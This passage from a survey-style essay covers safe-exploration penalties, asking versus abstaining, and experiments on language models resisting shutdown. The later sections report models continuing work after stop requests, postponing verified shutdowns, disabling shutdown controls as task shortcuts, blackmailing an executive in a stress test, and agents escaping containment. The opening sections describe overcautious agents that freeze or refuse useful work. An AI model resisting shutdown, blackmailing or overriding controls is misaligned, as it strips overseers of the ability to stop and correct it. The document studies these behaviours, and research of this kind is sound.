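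Suppose the server has ten possible states, all easy to reach from the baseline, and a clean-up permanently puts three of them out of reach. Then d is 0.3. If the clean-up earns a reward of 1, the agent goes ahead only if 1 − 0.3β is positive, so the weight β must be below about 3.3. The agent would do the clean-up at a weight of 3 but do nothing at a weight of 4.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure what the agent could still achieve instead of which states it could still reach. They are concerned with what happens after the designers notice a mistake in the reward. If a factory robot has already broken expensive equipment, correcting its reward comes too late. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

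penalty(a) = Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|,

reward = R(a) − λ × penalty(a) / Σ Qᵢ(nothing).

Here Qᵢ(a) is the most the agent could achieve on auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and λ is the weight. The auxiliary goals don't have to include the one the designers intended. Spilling paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue many goals will probably protect its ability to pursue the intended one too. In a small grid, five randomly generated goals were enough.

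This agent also stops working if the penalty's weight, λ, is too high. In Turner and colleagues' tests, reaching the target ends the run, after which the agent can achieve nothing on any auxiliary goal. The penalty is meant to detect damage such as broken vases, but it also counts this loss. Divided by the scale, the penalty is then exactly 1, so finishing a task with a reward of 1 is worth 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes, even if its work has damaged nothing.

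Turner and colleagues penalise gains in ability as well as losses to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. An agent about to be switched off will soon be unable to achieve anything, so disabling the off switch increases what it can achieve. If only losses counted, this would incur no penalty. In their tests, the versions that counted only losses disabled the switch, and the full version left it alone. A simpler version, which didn't look several steps ahead, left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at those values it could no longer finish tasks.

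But counting gains can discourage desirable changes, as Krakovna and colleagues note. A server agent that repaired a broken backup system would incur a penalty because the repair would make many goals easier to achieve.

Choosing the weight is the main practical difficulty. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each combination of penalty and test, and kept the one that did best on a hidden score, which the agent couldn't see and which measured what the designers actually wanted. Designers of a real server agent have no such score, and if they had one, they could use it as the reward.

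Turner and colleagues suggest lowering the weight until the agent starts to work effectively, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is too bold. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust the weight during use, raising it after harm and lowering it after safe actions. This method suits harms that a company can tolerate at a low rate.

### Baselines that make an agent undo its work

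The penalty also depends on the baseline that designers compare the world with. Using the state of the world when the agent started penalizes the agent for changes that other people cause. Krakovna and colleagues test this with a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can't restore the starting state, so agents with this baseline took the dish off the belt, unless they used a measure of change that was at its maximum whatever they did.

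Designers can instead compare the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. The agent then leaves the sushi alone, but it may undo the good it has done. In another test, a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a side effect, and the agent is penalized for it at every later step. With most of the measures that Krakovna and colleagues tried, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt, where it broke.

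A server agent could behave in the same way with a folder of contracts that the system will delete overnight. Suppose saving the folder earns 50, the penalty is 2 per step, and 18 steps remain. The agent ends up with 14 if it leaves the folder safe, but keeps nearly all of the 50 if it immediately puts the folder back in the deletion queue.

The remedy is to compare each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is then penalized once for saving the folder and has no later penalty to avoid. It also has to consider later effects, because a vase put on a conveyor belt isn't damaged until it reaches the end. With this baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility passed all three of Krakovna and colleagues' main tests, and Turner and colleagues' full version of attainable utility passed five tests.

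One of the three tests also shows why the size of the damage matters. The agent has to push a box out of its way, which it can't fully undo, but one direction leaves the box stuck in a corner and the other doesn't. A simple measure that checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline gives the maximum penalty in both cases, so the agent had no reason to choose the safer direction and pushed the box into the corner. An extremely cautious measure can therefore make an agent careless about further damage once it has to cause some irreversible change.

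All these tests took place in small grids. Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states, so a system with a million states would need a trillion comparisons. A company's server has far more than a million states.

### Abstaining when a situation is unfamiliar

The mentors described earlier can help an agent in an unfamiliar situation, but a mentor may not always be available. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that has nobody to ask. In each round, the agent sees a new situation and either commits, following a policy it already has, or abstains. Abstaining is always worth 0, while committing can gain at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent sees what committing is worth only when it commits, so it learns nothing by abstaining.

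Liaw and Plaut's agent, like that of Plaut and colleagues, has to judge new situations by familiar ones. Liaw and Plaut assume that committing is beneficial in the most familiar situation, and that its value changes by at most L for each unit of distance between situations. For example, if committing is worth 0.6 in the most familiar situation and L is 0.2, committing can't lose anything within a distance of 3. It can lose up to 1.4 at a distance of 10, and up to 199.4 at 1,000.

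Liaw and Plaut's algorithm sets a trusted region around the familiar situation. Inside the region, the agent commits unless its evidence already shows that committing would be harmful, and it abstains everywhere else. The region is larger for agents that will run for longer, because they can tolerate a larger total loss. Liaw and Plaut prove that the agent's average regret per round falls towards zero as the run gets longer, if the situations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

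The agent learns to do useful work without a mentor, which is a success for caution. But the guarantee weakens as the agent meets more unfamiliar situations, and it gets exponentially worse as the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation rises. It is most meaningful when a few dimensions are enough, and a server needs more than a few.

Liaw and Plaut also prove two negative results, one of which shows that caution is necessary. If very distant situations are common enough, an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. Standard algorithms that start by trying every action once take this risk.

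The other result shows when caution stops being useful. Suppose the agent has 1,000 rounds, every situation is at a distance of 1,000, and L is 1. Committing either gains 1 every time or loses 999 every time, with equal probability, and the agent can't tell which from what it knows. If it ever commits, it has a 50 per cent chance of losing 999, so its expected regret is about 500. If it never commits, it has a 50 per cent chance of missing a gain of 1 in each of the 1,000 rounds, so its expected regret is also 500. Either way, it loses about half a point per round compared with an agent that knew the answer. Liaw and Plaut conclude that no algorithm can guarantee useful learning in such a case and that the agent should always abstain.

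In the proof, the situations are farther away in longer runs, so the possible loss grows with the number of rounds. If the distance stayed at 1,000 and the agent had a million rounds, a single trial would be well worth making because it would risk only about a thousandth of a point per round. In the model, therefore, even a very large loss is acceptable if the agent has enough time to make up for it, but a company that loses its only database may not have that time.

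### Robots that stop in crowds

Robots that move among people face the same problem, which *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls the freezing robot problem. A robot crossing a busy hall predicts where each person might walk and treats those places as unsafe. Once the crowd is dense enough, every path forward looks unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) observes that a feasible path typically exists.

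*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) gives overly conservative predictions as one reason robots freeze in crowds, because together these predictions can rule out every possible movement. Better predictions are not enough to solve the problem. Even a robot that knew exactly where everyone would walk could freeze if it ignored that people make room for each other and would often make room for the robot too. If it assumes that they will walk as though it weren't there, it may never find a gap.

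The main remedy is to plan for people and the robot to avoid each other. *L2B* (2020) goes further and has the robot address pedestrians so that they clear a path, which is a simple form of asking. *Frozone* (2020) instead steers the robot away from areas where it would probably get stuck. It is meant for crowds of up to about one person per square metre, because freezing is hard to avoid in denser crowds unless people cooperate.

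The server agent could freeze for a similar reason if it refused to move any file that an employee might open in the next hour. Most employees would wait a minute if the agent told them what it was doing. But relying on cooperation is also risky, because a robot that expects people to step aside may meet someone who hasn't seen it.

### When doing nothing is unsafe

Most of these rules treat doing nothing as a safe fallback. Worst-case planners often score it zero, side-effect penalties usually don't apply to it, and Liaw and Plaut assume that abstaining never does harm. These assumptions fail when an agent is halfway through moving a database, because stopping then can do harm.

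Suppose the server agent is halfway through moving the customer records to a new machine, and new bookings are now going to both copies. Each hour the move is unfinished loses 20 points, because staff will have to reconcile the bookings later. Finishing the move has a 2 per cent chance of corrupting the records, which would lose 1,000 points, so the expected loss is 20 points. If the owner is asleep for another eight hours, stopping until they wake up loses 160 points, but an agent that assumes stopping loses nothing will still stop.

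An unsafe null action can also make an agent too bold. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. If the designers use that crash as the baseline, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Similarly, if stopping halfway through the move would corrupt the records, a penalty measured against stopping gives the server agent no reason to avoid corrupting them itself.

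Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better baseline for the car, such as following the road, but point out that this is hard to define without referring to a specific task. For a database move, engineers could keep the old copy in use until the new one is complete and checked. The agent could then stop at almost any point without doing harm. It would have to set this up before starting the move, which is also the best time to consult the owner.

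Some guarantees about corrigible agents depend on a similar assumption. Nayebi proves that an agent that ranks its safety goals in a strict order benefits people on average, assuming that immediate shutdown has an expected value of at least zero and that an overseer always switches the agent off when its action would be worse than shutdown. Without such assumptions, an agent can accept every shutdown command and still leave people worse off.

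### When a question is worth asking

The server example in the first section gave a rule for an owner who always answers correctly. If p is the probability that an action is harmful, L the loss if it is, and k the cost of a question, the agent should ask before acting when

p × L > k.

For an owner who makes mistakes, let c be the share of harmful actions the owner stops, b the share of good actions the owner wrongly blocks, and g the gain from a good action. The agent should then ask instead of acting alone when

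c × p × L > k + b × (1 − p) × g.

Suppose an agent can ask its owner before taking an action that has a 1 per cent chance of losing 500 points and otherwise gains 10. If the owner stops 80 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 10 per cent of good ones, asking prevents an expected loss of 4 points and gives up an expected gain of about 1. Asking is therefore worthwhile as long as the act of asking loses the agent less than about 3 points.

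An agent that would otherwise do nothing, however, should ask a reliable owner whenever (1 − p) × g is greater than k, because asking lets it do work it would have refused. With a 5 per cent chance of harm and a gain of 10, it should ask whenever k is below 9.5.

The penalty for asking a question can change from hour to hour. A question that normally loses 1 point would lose 31 if the owner were asleep for the next six hours while a filling disk lost 5 points an hour. Asking often may also make the answers worse. An owner who gets ten questions a day may read each one carefully, but after two hundred they may approve everything without reading it, so unnecessary questions can make the necessary ones less useful.

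An agent can ask fewer questions by asking about a whole group of files at once. Suppose it has 1,000 similar log files. There is a 0.05 per cent chance that the owner needs all of them, and otherwise the owner needs none. The penalty is 100 points for losing a needed file and 1 point for asking a question. Asking about a single file would prevent an expected loss of only 0.05 points, which doesn't justify the question. But asking about all the files at once prevents an expected loss of 50 points. This is better than asking about nearly every file, as the overcautious agent in the first section did.

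Combining questions with worst-case planning is harder than it seems. In the example with three possible goals, suppose asking a question carries a penalty of 1 and always reveals the right goal.

| Option | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the old files | 10 | 8 | −1 | 5.7 | −1 |
| Ask first | 9 | 7 | −1 | 5 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

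A strict worst-case planner won't ask for permission, because in the worst case the answer is no and the agent incurs the penalty for asking without gaining anything. If asking carried no penalty, it would only tie with doing nothing. Designers who want such an agent to ask questions instead of doing nothing therefore need a different rule for deciding when to ask.

They could use the average for this decision. With the values in the table, the agent would then clear the files without asking, because asking would lose 1 point and prevent an expected loss of only a third of a point. If clearing the files were worth −10 under goal C instead of −1, the agent would ask, because clearing them at once would be worth about 2.7 on average and asking would still be worth 5.

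### Training an agent to choose between acting and asking

Designers may not know these probabilities, but an agent can learn from experience when to ask, as the one in *The Oversight Game* did. The paper leaves an existing agent unchanged and adds a layer that chooses whether to carry out the agent's proposed action or ask the human. At the same moment, the human chooses whether to oversee. The human can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the agent has asked and the human has chosen to oversee.

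Both players received the same reward. In the lava experiment, an unsafe action reduced it by 50 points, asking and overseeing each reduced it by 0.1, and each step carried a small further penalty. A check by both players therefore reduced the reward by 0.2, and was worthwhile if it lowered the chance of an unsafe action by more than 0.4 percentage points. This is the same comparison as p × L > k, except that the players learned it by trial and error.

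The simulated human in this experiment could recognise lava but didn't know where the agent was going, and replaced the agent's proposed actions with random safe ones. During training, the violation rate fell from about 15 per cent to zero, and the share of steps in which the agent asked and the human oversaw fell from about half to 28 per cent. This is still a lot of oversight for a map with three patches of lava, though each check took little effort.

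The language-model experiment used 144 tasks, 30 of them reserved for testing. In one task, a user asks for a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without saying how much to trade or whether to buy or sell. After training, the agent asked the human at 99.4 per cent of risky steps and 3.9 per cent of safe ones, averaged over ten training runs. This is close to what a useful cautious agent should do. But the language model that played the human learned alongside the agent, whereas a real owner may be busy, tired or inconsistent.

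*The Oversight Game* also proves that if some pairs of policies avoid every unsafe action, one of those pairs needs the least oversight, and neither player can reduce that oversight by changing only its own policy while remaining safe. If each correction loses at most ε on the original task compared with following the original policy, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. With ε at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, the limit is 10 points. This result covers shutdown only if shutting down is nearly as good as continuing, which it isn't when the agent is halfway through moving a database.

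The approach needs designers who can say, for every state, which actions are unsafe. The agent also has to share the human's reward, since the human can't intervene unless the agent asks. The agent learns in which states to ask partly by making unsafe choices, so it has to be trained in a simulation or another setting where mistakes do no lasting damage.

These requirements don't cover the lava that Alice never thought of. If nobody has marked a danger as unsafe, this training gives the agent no reason to ask about it. Inverse reward design could help, because its candidate goals differ most on things that were missing from training. A designer could have the agent ask, instead of stop, when those goals differ strongly, though the agent would still need a safe way to wait for the answer.

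## Whether resistance to shutdown is likely enough to need a special design

Designing an agent to accept shutdown regardless of its goal tends to make it less useful. That loss is worth accepting only if agents without such a design would resist shutdown often enough, or harmfully enough, to matter. In theory, an agent has a reason to resist, because it usually achieves more of its goal by continuing to run. In experiments since 2025, language models have resisted shutdown in nearly every run of some tests and never in others, depending largely on how the researchers worded the instructions.

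### A shutdown notice in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research ran the best-known test and published the final version in 2026. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, which each model had to request one at a time. Partway through, the model saw a notice that its next request would shut it down. To comply, it only had to make that request. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer further problems.

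*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that the experiment included over 100,000 trials and that the highest rate of resistance was 97 per cent. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs when their instructions didn't mention shutdown. Adding an instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when told to allow shutdown even if this interfered with its current task. Its rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

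Most models also resisted shutdown more often when the researchers moved the instruction to allow it from the user's message to the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing rules. This happened even though models are supposed to rank the system prompt above anything the user types. Perez concludes that a model treats even a firm instruction as only one consideration among others. The models may also have given more weight to the user's message because it came later and contained the task.

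*How to Count AIs* (2026) describes Palisade's initial experiments, in which o3 resisted shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the instruction told it to allow "the machine", instead of "yourself", to be shut down. Models that already resisted did so more often when the prompt added that this computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. This is the clearest hint of self-preservation in the Palisade results, but it has other possible explanations. A model that will never run again can't finish its maths task, so it may resist in order to finish, or it may take the dramatic wording as a cue to act out a familiar story.

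### What clearer instructions changed

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind built a similar test in 2025 to find out why models resist shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning suggested that it was trying to finish the maths, which the user had also asked for. The researchers then varied the instructions. They measured compliance more strictly than Palisade did, counting anything other than an immediate request for the next problem as a failure.

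| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Allow shutdown if a notice appears | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before everything else, and requesting the next problem is the way to comply | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Shut down after submitting the answers | 100% |

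Each figure comes from about 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions, in about 500 runs each.

The last two rows are evidence against a strong drive to survive. A model with such a drive would have a reason to resist after finishing the maths, and a stronger one if it was about to be wiped. Palisade's researchers also attribute the behaviour mainly to a drive to finish the task. They found clear instructions less effective than the DeepMind team did, but the DeepMind team didn't test Grok 4, the model that resisted shutdown most in Palisade's tests.

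The DeepMind results don't distinguish a confused model from one that deliberately puts its task first. A model that can't tell which of two instructions has priority would resist under the vague wording and comply under the clear one, but so would a model that understands both and favours the task unless explicitly told not to. The clearer instructions also changed two things at once, because they explained how to comply as well as which instruction came first. Before this change, the model sometimes did nothing, apparently treating inaction as the way to accept shutdown.

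It is also unclear whether the model treated the notice as real. In a third of the runs where Gemini failed to comply under the original instructions, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. The share was 89 per cent among failures that occurred despite an instruction to allow shutdown. Separately, 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, which could matter for a system that receives thousands of stop commands a day.

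### Requests to stop during coding work

*ShutdownMod*, a paper Thornley co-wrote, tests how models respond to shutdown requests during more ordinary work. The researchers take a record of an agent doing a task, cut it off at some point, add a request to stop, and ask a model to continue from there. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first check a digital signature that shows whether the request came from its trusted operator. Postponing, refusing and proposing further work all count as non-compliance.

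The researchers tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three collections: software bugs to fix (SWE-bench Verified), command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2) and recorded sessions of real developers working with coding agents (SWE-chat). They used six requests, such as a plain order to stop, a scheduled shutdown and a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget. They inserted each request at ten points in each task, for a total of 63,000 tests. They also ran a smaller set of tests on the first two collections without a signature check.

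| Model | Bugs, with check | Bugs, no check | Command line, with check | Command line, no check | Developer sessions, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 8.7% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 11.0% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 0% |
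| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 3.7% | 0% | 23.0% | 0% |

With the check available, non-compliance averaged 0.8 per cent on the bugs, 3.6 per cent on the command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent on the developer sessions. Without it, non-compliance averaged about 12 per cent across the bugs and command-line tasks. In most of those failures, the model carried on working rather than refusing or postponing.

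A model without a signature check has good reason to be wary of a stop request, since someone may have planted it. The researchers hid fake stop requests in files and query results that the models read during their work. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests and Grok 4.6 for 15. Qwen, which ignored more genuine requests than any other model on the command-line tasks, stopped for none. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges at the request of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. An agent that obeys every stop command is easy to sabotage, so some of the non-compliance in tests without a signature check reflects reasonable caution.

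Doubt about the sender can't explain every failure. In the developer sessions, 61 per cent of non-compliant replies came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. These replies made up a little under 1 per cent of all replies in those sessions. Kimi, for example, confirmed a scheduled shutdown but still postponed it because it had not yet submitted a finished fix. Some of the non-compliant replies were probably mistakes, though. In 19 per cent of all non-compliant replies in the developer sessions, the model agreed to stop without asking for a delay, but chose the option to postpone.

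Several details suggest that unfinished work is part of the reason. In all three collections, models complied most often when they were told that the task had been cancelled, which left them nothing to finish. On the bugs, DeepSeek's non-compliance rose from 1.6 per cent near the start of the record to 6.1 per cent near the end, and claims that the work was nearly done became more common. Kimi took one budget warning as a reason to hurry, although the warning included an order to stop. The command-line results fit this explanation less well. Qwen's non-compliance there fell from 21.6 to 2.9 per cent over the course of the record, mostly because it became less suspicious of the requests.

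These rates are far below the 88 to 95 per cent in Palisade's test, but the two experiments measured different things. Palisade's models were given a task and told what would happen next, but they were not ordered to stop unless the researchers added an instruction to allow shutdown. They counted as resisting only if their actions succeeded, whereas *ShutdownMod* counts a proposal to continue and blocks the proposed commands. *ShutdownMod* also tested newer models. Resistance was related to capability differently in the two experiments. The most capable models resisted most in Palisade's test, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 were among the most compliant in *ShutdownMod* when they could check the request.

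The developer sessions also make it less likely that models behaved well only because they recognised a test. Two other language models rated how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The developer sessions scored 0.79 on average, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of genuine use and below the 0.95 for the bugs and nearly 0.98 for the command-line tasks.

However, *ShutdownMod* tests only what a model does after a request arrives. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. The models were also pursuing goals given in their prompts, so the results reveal little about a model that acquired a harmful goal in training.

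### Whether incentives or threats change behaviour

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested more directly what leads models to break rules of this kind. In *Instrumental Choices*, they gave ten models seven office-style computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually prohibited. In several tasks, the shortcut meant interfering with a maintenance or shutdown control, for example to keep a machine available until the agent had submitted its analyses. They then changed one feature of the situation at a time.

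The models took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took one. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, so that a model could succeed only by taking the shortcut, the rate rose from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Telling the model that success was critical made no difference, and adding a threat to its existence lowered the rate by only half a percentage point. When the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it less often if it didn't help with the task.

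This supports the instrumental argument in a limited form. The models responded to what was useful for their task, which fits the theory, but not to the threat to their existence. In 74 of the 83 cases where a review of the records confirmed that a model took a shortcut for its task, the model had tried the official procedure first. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no evidence of coherent long-term planning against users. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, reminding them of the policy reduced shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4 in 18.

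Tests that put models under more pressure produce much higher rates. Perez cites an Anthropic study in which leading models, placed in a fictional company and facing replacement, blackmailed an executive in 79 to 96 per cent of runs. In a separate benchmark of realistic, harmless situations, resistance to shutdown had a rate of about 16 per cent, among the lowest for the kinds of misbehaviour covered. These experiments show what models can do under pressure, but they don't measure how often models do it in normal use.

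In 2026, Yujin Potter and colleagues studied whether models protect other models from shutdown. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues classify the study as a stress test with a special framing, so its results don't measure how often this happens in everyday work either. Protecting another model would be harder to explain as an attempt to finish a task, unless the task depended on that model.

### Thorstad's case against the usual arguments

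Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will. He asks instead whether it is hard to build a competent agent that would shut down when its actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. He considers four arguments that it is hard and finds a missing premise in each.

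The instrumental argument starts from a single goal, but an agent may have several. Suppose the server agent values both clearing space and following its owner's wishes. Disabling the stop command might gain it 4 points on the first goal and lose it 20 on the second. So an agent won't necessarily try to survive just because survival helps with one of its goals. Someone who uses the argument has to say what else the agent wants and how strongly. An argument that the agent would cause a catastrophe needs even more support, because a catastrophe would prevent the agent from achieving many of its possible goals. For instance, an agent that keeps a business's bookings in order needs there to be customers.

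*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) finds a similar gap in formal work on agents that keep their options open. In its example, an agent can enter one of two rooms or a state of permanent shutdown. Agents tend to avoid the shutdown state because nothing can follow it. But this tendency would lead to catastrophe only if agents regarded completely disempowering humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown, which is a much stronger condition than avoiding one bad state in a small model.

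Thorstad gives four reasons why Palisade's experiment can't fill the gap. First, the models' task involved no significant harm. Second, the experiment was a single study of a single task. Third, most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from Grok 4, one of thirteen models. Fourth, the DeepMind team removed the behaviour in the models it tested by making the instructions even clearer. *ShutdownMod* and *Instrumental Choices* weaken the second reason by adding many more tasks, but not the first, because neither put a model in a position where carrying on would plainly cause a disaster.

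Thorstad challenges one assumption of Thornley's first theorem, that an agent doesn't object to tampering with the shutdown button as such. The theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down, and a request can change an agent's choice. Thorstad compares this with his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to.

First, a request to stop is evidence of danger. Suppose continuing is worth 5 points to the agent but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000. The agent expects to gain about 4 points, so it continues. If an urgent request to stop raises its estimate of the danger to 5 per cent, it expects to lose about 45 points and has a reason to shut down. Second, an agent that cares about people's wishes will rank ignoring a request below honouring it, even if everything that follows is the same. It does not satisfy the theorem's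 assumption once someone has made a request.

The fourth argument comes from a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), about an agent in a situation that its training never covered. Suppose its learned reward function gives 1 point per step for being shut down and 0.2 for a state in which it can remain, so shutdown is best. Swapping the two rewards makes staying on best. With nine such states instead of one, each reward function that favours shutdown has nine counterparts, made by similar swaps, that don't. If training is equally likely to produce any of these functions, the chance that the agent prefers shutdown is at most one in ten.

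Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. A system that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because no albino snake appeared in its training. Similarly, an agent that has often stopped when asked will probably comply with a new request to stop. He thinks it is sensible to include shutdown requests and catastrophic risks in training, but points out that this is an ordinary improvement to training and doesn't depend on the theorem.

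### How far the replies succeed

Defenders of the instrumental argument can accept nearly all the experimental findings. Their argument requires only a goal that shutdown would interrupt, not a survival instinct, and the Palisade and DeepMind results suggest that agents resist shutdown for this reason. Defenders would say the behaviour is just as dangerous even though the agent reasons its way to it afresh in each task, from whatever goal its user has given it. They would add that a clear instruction can stop the agent from resisting shutdown, but the same reasoning may lead it to other harmful steps that nobody thought to forbid.

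Sceptics answer that being able to control models with instructions is a real safeguard. If developers can write in plain language that stopping when told to takes priority over the task, and capable models obey, the worst cases become much easier to avoid. An agent that gets its goal from a prompt is also less worrying than one with a goal of its own, which no prompt could remove. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether such instructions will still work after companies have trained agents much more intensively to complete long tasks.

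Thorstad's point about requests as evidence holds only for an agent that cares about the harm its owner fears. An urgent warning about human deaths would not lower a paperclip maximiser's estimate of how many paperclips it will make. Thorstad replies that people who expect such agents must justify that expectation, since an agent can fall well short of doing everything people want without being indifferent to an emphatic warning of catastrophe. Thornley's design is meant for the case where other attempts to give the agent good values have failed, and it remains unproven whether that case is likely enough to design for.

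Timing also matters. Thorstad adds the request before the agent decides whether to interfere with the button, but a capable agent may act earlier, when there is no request to learn from or respect. It could make itself hard to do without or leave its mistakes out of its reports. None of the main shutdown experiments tests this well, even though an agent that wanted to avoid shutdown would often find it easier to prevent a request than to defy one.

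Resistance to shutdown can also do serious damage short of catastrophe. A server's owner needs to be able to stop an agent that is deleting the wrong folder, and an agent that carries on because it has nearly finished is a problem even if it has no long-term plans. If agents ignored or postponed 1 per cent of genuine stop requests, a company that sent 10,000 a year would see this happen about 100 times. Thorstad's argument is limited to existential risk, so it doesn't weaken this reason for better design.

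However, such a company may not need to change the agent's preferences. Perez observes that a model's output has no effect until a program carries it out, so the owner can stop the agent by revoking its access or cutting its connection, whatever the model writes. Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis. Where a stop was possible in principle, the usual obstacle was that nobody had the authority or the technical means to stop the system. For agentic systems, the obstacle was mostly a lack of technical means.

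Perez cites the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as proof that agents outside the laboratory can defeat attempts to contain or stop them. The agents escaped, but Hugging Face detected the intrusion and ended it without needing their cooperation. The incident is therefore better evidence that agents can escape containment than that they can resist being stopped. Still, an owner can't stop an agent by revoking its access without knowing what access it has.

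### The safety tax

Thorstad's example of a high safety tax is the performance lost by Thornley's neutral agents. He compares their reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. The argument is that you would be richer if you didn't pay, whether or not the authorities jail you, so you shouldn't pay. This ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. A neutral agent likewise does its best for each length of time it might run, but ignores the effect of its actions on how long it runs.

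In the earlier example with coins worth 2 and 4, a neutral agent averages 3 instead of 4. If the larger coin were worth 100, the agent would average 51 instead of 100. The gap grows without limit as the prize for the longer run increases, because the neutral agent never becomes more likely to press the button.

Cullen and colleagues have a partial reply. The agent picks a run length at random only where it can determine that length exactly. Elsewhere it follows Neutrality+, so it would still invest for later. But it would give up nothing to gain more time, even when its owner wanted it to have more time. In one of the *Instrumental Choices* tasks, the official procedure included asking for an extension before a machine closed. If the machine's closure also ended the agent's run, a neutral agent would have no reason to spend effort on that request.

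An agent that weighs how its actions affect its running time can ask for a useful extension, but for the same reason it can see the value of blocking a shutdown. It is therefore difficult to design an agent that asks for extensions without losing the protection against resistance to shutdown. The owner can reduce the number of missed extensions by deciding on them personally, but must be attentive at the right moment.

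Cullen and colleagues have since tested language models in situations where they could give something up to influence when they were shut down. Training for neutrality lowered the average probability that they did so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the model's most likely choice fell from more than half to almost zero. The training carried over to a new kind of choice, but the average probabilities are still far from the zero that the theory requires. At present, then, an owner who used this design would lose some performance and get only incomplete protection.

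Other solutions may be less wasteful than the one in Thorstad's example. Under the assumptions of Hudson's proof, an agent with a transformed goal performs as well as it did with its original goal until the first update request. Adding clear shutdown requests to ordinary training, or a signature check to the software around a model, should also interfere little with the model's work. The case against a more wasteful design is strongest where measures like these are enough.

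Suppose a special design reduces the value of an agent's work by 5 points a year, and one successful act of resistance would lose 1,000 points. The design is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of such an act by more than 0.5 percentage points. If the loss would be a million points, the threshold falls to 0.0005 percentage points. Advocates who have a catastrophe in mind can therefore justify almost any reduction in value with a very small probability of resistance. Thorstad's criticism matters here because he questions the grounds for believing even in that small probability.

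### Evidence that could move either side

Sceptics would have to reconsider if several capable models often defied verified stop requests that clearly had priority, in work where continuing would do obvious harm. The replies that followed a successful signature check in *ShutdownMod* offer a little evidence of this, but they are rare, come mainly from a few models, and involved only slight harm from continuing. Evidence that agents act in advance to make a stop request less likely would matter more, since clear instructions about obeying requests wouldn't prevent that behaviour.

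*ShutdownMod* recommends testing models deliberately trained to be misaligned, and models told to choose their own goals. If such models accepted shutdown as readily as ordinary ones, and didn't try to prevent the request, the instrumental argument for expecting resistance would look much weaker as a prediction about real systems.

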